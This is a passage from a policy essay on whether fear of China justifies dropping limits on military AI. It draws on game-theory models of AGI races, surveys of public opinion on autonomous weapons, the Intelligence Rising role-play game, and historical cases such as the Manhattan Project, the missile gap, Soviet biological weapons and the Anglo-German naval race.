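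Supporters of the China argument can use the same formula, because safety also rises with the lead. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety of 0.6, the same as halving enmity to 0.5 with a lead of 0.3. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this point when he wrote that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on safety. But the argument supports lifting a weapons ban only if lifting it lengthens the lead.

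### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. The table gives the average risk implied by their formulas when capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
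| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting them would help. This total ignorance is never worse than each team knowing only its own capability, or than everyone's capability being public. Of those two cases, the public one is safer if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with taking risks.

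Adding teams usually raises the risk but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Most of the teams in the real competition are companies, and there are at least four of these: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The percentages show only which changes raise or lower the risk if the assumptions hold. They are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales.

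### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams have already decided to race and choose only how careful to be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still gets AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the greater risk of catastrophe.

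A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where both prefer joint caution but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* = 1 and a coordination game if *c* = 3.

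In the coordination game, given their payoffs, caution is the better choice when the chance of a cautious rival exceeds the gain divided by the cost, which here is two thirds. Race talk can make caution the worse choice by lowering the estimated chance that the rival will be cautious or by raising the perceived advantage of winning. If governments came to see the difference between winning and losing as 16 instead of 8, the gain would be 4, which is more than the cost of 3, so no amount of trust would make caution worthwhile.

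Abraham and colleagues find that when the countries decide repeatedly until AGI arrives, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. They assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. If American officials feared losing control of AI and Chinese officials didn't, or vice versa, the result could differ.

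Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse than losing to a rival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with maximum enmity considers the two equally bad. Roussel and colleagues also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

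- If both countries fear a disaster enough, both pause.
- If both fear the rival's victory more, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other.
- The leader may pause while the country behind it sees a chance to catch up and keeps racing.

People who make the China argument usually describe the last of these, with America as the leader that pauses. In the model, it happens only if the country behind considers a disaster bearable. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, but they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

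Other researchers have looked for ways to slow a race. According to Abraham and colleagues, Han and co-authors (2021) studied how competitors could reward or punish one another, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how changes in what competitors know can promote cooperation.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It accepts for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

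If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. If Chinese spies got into it, China could copy the work and keep up, but if they couldn't, China would have a stronger reason to attack. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent this. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy, which the race is supposed to protect.

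Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Read in the way that fits their argument, their payoff table gives a country 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also shows restraint is above about 11%, so even highly imperfect inspections could be good enough.

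Another of their examples shows how much this depends on the payoffs. They imagine an American government that is 90% confident it can control its superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. That government compares a 10% risk of ruin from building with a 20% risk from holding back, so it builds, even though it thinks China will probably hold back. Katzke and Futerman reply that this comparison leaves out the danger of war and the threat to democracy, which is a good reply only to a government that believes in those dangers.

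*The Manhattan Trap* is much less hopeful about limiting military AI in general than about limiting superintelligence. It argues that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but could not distinguish most military AI from civilian AI. It therefore considers a treaty on all AI infeasible and leaves autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements. The companies' use restrictions concern this more ordinary military AI, so the paper's objection to Aschenbrenner's race is strong but applies only weakly to giving soldiers current models.

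### Kreps on racing and stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close the others are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge one another. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

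Kreps wants to combine speed with openness. Governments and companies would disclose test results, the size of their computing clusters and their energy use, without giving away the models. She concedes that this creates another prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She thinks China might choose secrecy for that reason. A race could make the secrecy problem worse by giving each side more to hide. Her case is weak without openness.

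Kreps is concerned with a different danger from Armstrong and colleagues, although her conclusion appears to contradict their finding that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close takes more risks with its own technology. Kreps is worried about a government that attacks because it wrongly believes its rival is about to overtake it. A published test score could both prevent such an attack and encourage a team to be less careful.

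Miles Brundage, another contributor, sees the speed itself as the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do so. He adds that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. If competition explains the rest, the change is evidence for the mechanism Armstrong and colleagues described, though among companies rather than countries.

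### Deterring a race with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to deter each other from racing. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The proposal is surprising coming from Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang, who had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

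In the prisoner's dilemma above, arming alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. Suppose a country that arms alone gets only 1 if its rival successfully sabotages the effort. If sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time, arming alone is worth less than 3 on average, so each country does better to show restraint if the other does. The threat of sabotage could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided that each side can see what the other is building and believes that the other would carry out the threat.

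Both conditions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they don't rule out war if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, stresses that it is hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage if nobody can prove who was responsible. A threat to destroy data centres could also start a spiral, because even a government with no plan to dominate anyone would want to hide and defend its own.

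In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, arguing that the United States should prepare to withstand hostile AI, whoever develops it first. Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattack doesn't threaten anybody, so it should provoke less of a response than sabotage would.

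### A weapons ban in these models

Models of AGI races are about how fast a team builds and how careful it is, and a ban on weapons use changes neither. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a company that lets the Pentagon choose targets with its AI has not lowered its safety level or increased its capability. Dropping the ban could still increase enmity, because China may fear an American victory more if it expects the winning system to go straight to the Pentagon. That effect is plausible, but nobody has estimated it.

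The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma fit better, because in them countries decide whether to arm. But one company's limits don't decide that for its country. When Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, the Pentagon kept arming with other suppliers, so China had no American restraint to respond to. A limit would count as a move in either game only if it bound the government or all its main suppliers.

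The suppliers, however, did play a similar game. Suppose OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all preferred to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as long as the others kept them too. With the stag hunt payoffs above, each would keep its limits only if it saw more than a 50% chance that all three others would do the same. If a company gave each of the others an 80% chance and treated their decisions as independent, the chance that all three kept their limits would be about 51%, barely enough.

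The supply chain risk designation made it worse to hold out alone. If the value of holding out alone fell from 1 to −1, a company would need to be more than 75% sure that all three others would hold out, or about 91% sure of each. The companies may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wanted the contract most of all. In that case, the limits would not have survived even if each company had been certain that the others would hold out.

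## Surveys, experiments and role-play exercises

In the stag hunt, a government's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do. Researchers can test whether people's views shift in the same way by telling some of them that a rival is building AI weapons and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't told. Others have had groups act out an AI race, with players playing governments and companies. Most of the survey questions concern autonomous weapons, one of the two uses at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

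### What Americans accept if others have the weapons

Most Americans opposed autonomous weapons when asked about them without further information. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?* that 55% opposed such weapons and 53% supported a new campaign to ban them. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61% of respondents across 26 countries were opposed and 22% were in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, commissioned that poll.

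Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm this opposition was. He asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. Opposition was weaker than it had first appeared. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he later told an audience at Colgate University that people are also more likely to support the weapons if they hear that other nations are developing them.

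Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz defended it in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and discussed how much answers depend on the wording of the question. Respondents who are told that a robot will save soldiers' lives judge a robot that does save them, but nobody knows whether real ones would. Information about rivals is easier to check, but respondents cannot check it during a survey, so they answer as if it were true. The experiment therefore measures what people would accept if a rival had such weapons, whether or not one does.

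Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the clearest figures on how rivals' development of military AI affects public support for it. In August 2018, about ten weeks after Google announced its AI Principles, Brookings researchers asked 2,000 American internet users whether "AI technologies" should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be "if we know adversaries already are developing them". The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and region.

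| Answer | Adversaries not mentioned | Adversaries already developing them |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 18% | 29% |
| Possibly yes | 12% | 16% |
| Possibly no | 11% | 9% |
| Definitely no | 27% | 16% |
| Don't know or no answer | 32% | 30% |

(Brookings' own list gives 2% for "don't know" on the first question, which must be a misprint, since the other answers add up to 68%.)

Support for the United States developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% when respondents had to assume that its adversaries were doing so. Supporters then outnumbered opponents, but were still fewer than half of the respondents. The share who were unsure hardly changed, so the net effect was about as large as if one person in seven had switched from no to yes.

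The 15 points may exaggerate the effect. Brookings does not describe dividing its respondents into random groups, so the same people apparently answered both questions in a row. Someone who has just said no may take the second question as an invitation to reconsider. The phrase "if we know" also removes any doubt about what the adversaries are doing, which real news about China seldom does. But the researchers did not name an adversary, and naming China might have had a stronger effect. It is also unclear what the extra 15% were accepting, because "AI technologies" for warfare could mean anything from translation software to a drone that picks its own targets.

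*AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, finds that learning that other countries are already developing lethal autonomous weapons increases support for these weapons. It concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that people regard as taboo. But the effect also appeared when the other countries were allies. Americans have little reason to fear an attack by Britain or France, so that fear cannot be the whole explanation. Respondents may have thought that a weapon must be acceptable if friendly democracies are building it, or they may have disliked falling behind any other country.

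In the same experiment, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People who hear about a rival's weapons thus become more willing to build their own without becoming less willing to negotiate. This is sensible, since a country that has the weapons can offer to give them up. The result strengthens the case for a treaty more than the case for a company's use restriction, which requires nothing of the rival.

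Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, distinguish people who object to autonomous weapons in themselves from people who object to what they expect the weapons to do. Moral conviction is common, but some opposition depends on outcomes. News of a Chinese programme should mostly affect the second group, because it changes the likely consequences of going without the weapons. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to change their mind on hearing such news.

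### Distrust of China

If fear of China were an important source of support for military AI, people who distrust China should favour it more. The survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) can test this. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

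Respondents also rated how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was linked to slightly greater support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. In Finland, someone who rated Russia one point lower rated military AI 0.05 points higher. The method could therefore detect a link between distrust and support, even a small one.

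This is evidence against the simple explanation that Americans accept military AI because they fear China, but it is not conclusive. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned the analysis by country when they registered the study. Their calculation also adjusts for how hawkish people are, and hawks were more supportive. If some Americans want a strong military because of China, their support might therefore be counted as an effect of hawkishness. Distrusting China is also different from hearing that it has built a particular weapon, which the experiments tested.

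People's general opinion of AI affected their support for its military use much more than any rival country did. Each additional point in their rating of AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for military use, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. The benefits they rated were mostly civilian, such as economic growth and better crisis management. A popular chatbot may therefore increase public acceptance of military AI more than a speech about China would.

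More puzzlingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the security dilemma may explain this, since people who think AI is dangerous and expect other states to have it may feel that their own army needs it. Another explanation they offer is that people who rate both the risks and the benefits highly simply think AI is important. Because the survey asked everyone the same questions at one time, it cannot show which explanation is right.

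In another experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They suspected that earlier experiments had inflated approval by using terrorists as targets. The type of enemy made no significant difference to approval. This suggests that facing an aggressive state, which is closer to how American officials describe China, does not by itself make people more permissive. The experiment does not show what happens if the enemy has autonomous weapons too.

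### Chinese respondents

In both of these studies, Chinese respondents were more favourable to military AI than most others. Propaganda and caution about criticising the army may both play a part, but Jungherr and colleagues found similarly high support in Taiwan, a democracy that would be the target of a Chinese invasion. Only about 5% of the variation in their data was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. In China, as everywhere else, the system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses.

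Chinese respondents also seem to want limits on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, finds support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. The question was about AI in general, not weapons, but the result is some evidence against the claim that rules would constrain America while China, unlike America, does not want them.

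None of these studies told Chinese respondents that the United States was developing military AI. Doing so would be the most useful experiment for finding out whether the arms race feeds itself, because that requires both sides to react. If Chinese support also rose by 15 points, it would show that news of a rival's program has the same effect on both publics, though not that the Chinese government follows public opinion.

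### Polls during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two American polls taken within days of the break in February 2026 found support for the kind of limits Anthropic was defending. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. *Flash Survey* (2026), its memo for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that voters in both parties demand human control of AI and oppose surveillance without a warrant. Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents the results of that poll. It was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was not neutral, since its vice president of policy had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply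 chain risk.

The Brookings figures suggest that fewer people would support a limit on American weapons if the question emphasized Chinese ones, though support for a limit on surveillance might not fall.

People who want a limit don't necessarily want a company to set it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in the United States, China, Britain and Germany preferred governments to firms as the authority over AI. When Brookings asked in 2018 who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, only 11% chose the leaders of private companies, 9% chose legislators, and half didn't know. The public thus seems to agree with Anthropic about what the limits should be and with the Pentagon that a company should not have the final say. A law containing Anthropic's two limits would satisfy both preferences.

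### Intelligence Rising

Participants in a role-play exercise make decisions and deal with the other players' responses, while survey respondents only give opinions. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, from an unstructured exercise that began in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

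Typically, 8 to 12 people divide into four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose their moves without knowing one another's choices, and the facilitator then works out the combined results. A team may take two political actions of its own invention, such as imposing a blockade, signing a treaty or bribing a rival's engineers, and it also divides its researchers among AI projects. It can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power.

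The race ends with what the designers call radically transformative AI, which is roughly AGI. A team that builds it rolls a die to find out whether it is safe, and safety research during the game improves the odds. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and it is possible for every team to lose.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how often things happened in words and seldom in numbers:

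| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through their companies, with money or contracts | Most games |
| The two governments raced directly | A large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few |
| American companies agreed to build autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy | Quite a few |
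| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly | Few, and defections were common |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few |
| A team that was ready to deploy its AI held it back because of safety concerns | Never |

In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice in the last row. Many players knew about the dangers of AI, and companies in the game spent a good deal of time lecturing governments about safety. They still cut corners near the end. Games went better when the governments had built trust over years, or when players paused before reaching the final stage. Agreements that the two governments drafted hastily at the end often collapsed in cyberattacks or fighting.

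In the games, the bargaining over autonomous weapons resembled what happened later. Players representing the US government asked the companies for such weapons, and the companies argued among themselves. Some refused, but others did the work, often in secret, in exchange for something they wanted. This fits the commercial explanation of the companies' reversals at least as well as it fits the China argument, although the facilitators do not report what the players said to persuade one another. The games were less accurate about the government's methods. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act against a company, whereas Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic over two contract terms.

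The designers built much of the race into the rules, so it would be a mistake to treat these frequencies as forecasts: companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and technology advances faster than the designers expected when they wrote the game. They wanted to teach people about catastrophic risks. Every group played a game about a race, so without a comparison group the results cannot show whether calling it a race made the players compete harder. To test that, the facilitators could keep the rules the same but brief half the groups about a contest and the other half about a shared hazard.

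The record of the games is also thin. The three facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the record of the rest depends largely on memory. They also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study. The authors acknowledge these problems. The facilitators discussed their experiences with each other during those years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

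The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. In at least ten games most of them worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies, so they were closer to the relevant people than the respondents to any of the surveys. But they were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and no in-person game took place in China. The "Chinese government" was usually a few Westerners guessing what Beijing would do. They tended to play it as cautious and consistent, often more so than the American team, which is better evidence of the players' own views than of how the Communist Party would act.

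If players know when a role-play exercise will end, they can cheat in the last turn without anyone punishing them later. Governments expect to deal with each other for decades, which is one of the conditions under which restraint can last. Officials also risk their careers and, in a war, other people's lives, which could make them more careful than the players, or more afraid of being the one who let China win.

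### From an answer to a decision

Mentioning a rival shifts public opinion enough to matter in politics. In the Brookings survey, it turned a 9-point lead for opponents of military AI into a 20-point lead for supporters. Politicians would have good reason to mention China when seeking public consent for AI weapons, and no reason to avoid the subject when seeking consent for a treaty.

Survey respondents say whether America should have AI weapons, while a company's board decides whether the Pentagon may use an existing model, on what terms and at what price, with advice from lawyers and salespeople. The board also has to consider employees, whose letters did more to change Google's policy in 2018 than any opinion poll. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without announcing the change, so it had no need to persuade the public by citing competition with China.

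Officials differ even more from the typical respondent. Brookings' respondents had to imagine that adversaries were building AI weapons, whereas the Pentagon's staff had worked on that assumption since at least 2017, so one more sentence about China would probably change few minds there. Evidence that China was holding back might change them, but none of these experiments gave anyone that information.

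## Earlier arms races as evidence

Brookings told its survey respondents to assume that adversaries were building AI weapons. Governments in earlier rivalries had to find out what the other side was doing, and they were often wrong. The United States twice armed against a threat that was absent or far smaller than it believed, first a German atomic bomb and then a Soviet lead in missiles. It also gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. Britain faced a real German naval challenge before the First World War and outbuilt Germany.

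### The atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the American government to build an atomic bomb had fled Europe, and they feared that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might drop such bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew as much as the Americans did.

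That same month Germany decided against a crash programme. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans, who knew roughly the same physics, decided that summer to start building.

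The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Time reported that he later told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

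Groves had good reason to want proof that Germany had no atomic bomb project, since the Allies could have lost London if he had wrongly assumed there was none. But nobody can prove that a secret project doesn't exist, so his standard would have kept the Manhattan Project going for almost as long as the war lasted.

By then the bomb had other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The recollection appears in *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an article he wrote four decades later, and he does not claim to give Groves's exact words. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

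Hardly anyone followed Rotblat. Some colleagues told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Once he had announced his decision, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he could not argue with his colleagues. The officers had also compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, which their chief admitted was worthless.

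Belfield and Ruhl call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, but they think the scientists were right to start it in 1942, given what they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources for the rest of the war, since the project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. Soviet spies also stole the project's secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. Defenders would answer that the project may have shortened the war with Japan, but that was not the reason for starting it.

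The history of the atomic bomb shows that a decision can long outlast the reason for it. If companies drop their limits on military AI because they fear a Chinese programme, and that fear turns out to be exaggerated, they may not restore the limits, because by then the armed forces will depend on the models and the companies on the revenue.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history written for the CIA, compares the American intelligence estimate from February 1960 with what analysts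 later found.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The estimate for mid-1961 was thus at least 35 times too high. The analysts knew that the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that they would deploy it in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one.

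There were signs of this at the time. In August 1959 a panel of experts learned of only 15 further tests since the previous November. It had expected 20 to 30, and it concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort. In February 1960 the CIA's analysts still hadn't identified a single launch site. The armed services and the CIA also disagreed about how many missiles there would be by mid-1961. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), their 1960 forecasts were 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

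Congress was suspicious of lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, presented a more moderate estimate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the agency had changed its "yardstick". The previous year, a secretary of defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

Spies, intercepted communications and satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces that September's estimate, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, as recalling that the estimate was "exactly four". Later analysis did arrive at four, but the estimate itself was more cautious. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, so the gap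 was in America's favour, though the Air Force still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

The same evidence confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. The Americans had been wrong about one kind of missile and right about another. A claim that China is ahead "in AI" could likewise be wrong about the best models and right about cheap drones.

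John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap. In February 1961 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, according to Military Wiki, but the administration still expanded the American programme. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have built so many if it had known more about Soviet plans.

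The Soviet force grew too. A later estimate published by the US State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 it was larger than the American one. The analysts of 1961 had expected American missile building to influence Soviet goals. But they also thought Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs all along, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The case partly fits the spiral model, but nobody can say how much of the growth was a response to American missile building.

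The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old estimates of Soviet missiles "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but "reasonable" is a fair description of analysts who had to interpret Soviet boasts before they had good photographs. It is less apt for the politicians who treated the highest figures as the safest ones. Overestimates can also do harm, for example by leading a country to build weapons that its rival may then respond to.

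### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention allows defensive research and does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Americans had hoped it would obey. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked with diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials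 blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

This is the best historical case for those who distrust restraint. A rival signed a treaty, broke it on a huge scale and hid the violation for most of two decades. The NSCAI expected Russia or China to do much the same with a ban on autonomous weapons.

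It is less clear that American restraint encouraged the Soviets. They had a programme long before 1969, and Soviet biologists pressed for a larger one because new genetic techniques might make new weapons possible. Ken Alibek, who was second in command at Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the American programme was continuing in secret. If most Soviet leaders thought so too, they were not taking advantage of American restraint. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and convinced the Soviets that the American one had ended.

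The United States also lost little by giving up biological weapons. Its military had doubted the value of weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather, and it could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its programme, though a war might have changed that. A country can therefore give up a weapon unilaterally without losing much when it has another way to deter or defeat that weapon. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons might meet this condition as long as missile defences and supervised drones do the same job. A ban on all military use of AI would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

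### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany decided in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a navy so strong that Britain would risk too much by fighting it. Britain depended on the sea for its food and trade and saw the German fleet as a threat to its survival. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own, so both countries had to start building up their battle fleets again almost from scratch.

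Britain tried restraint early on. A new Liberal government cut the naval building programme in 1906 and hoped that a peace conference at The Hague in 1907 would discuss limits on armaments. Germany refused to discuss them, and in 1908 it raised its own building rate to four large ships a year.

Even this real race included a false alarm. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts faster than its published programme, and they told Parliament that it might have 17 by the spring of 1912. After a public outcry, Britain ordered eight ships in a single year instead of four. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts, and it had built none in secret.

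Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. But Germany also had to pay for a large army against France and Russia, and in 1913 Tirpitz accepted that Britain would keep a clear naval lead. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17 or so, and it kept control of the sea.

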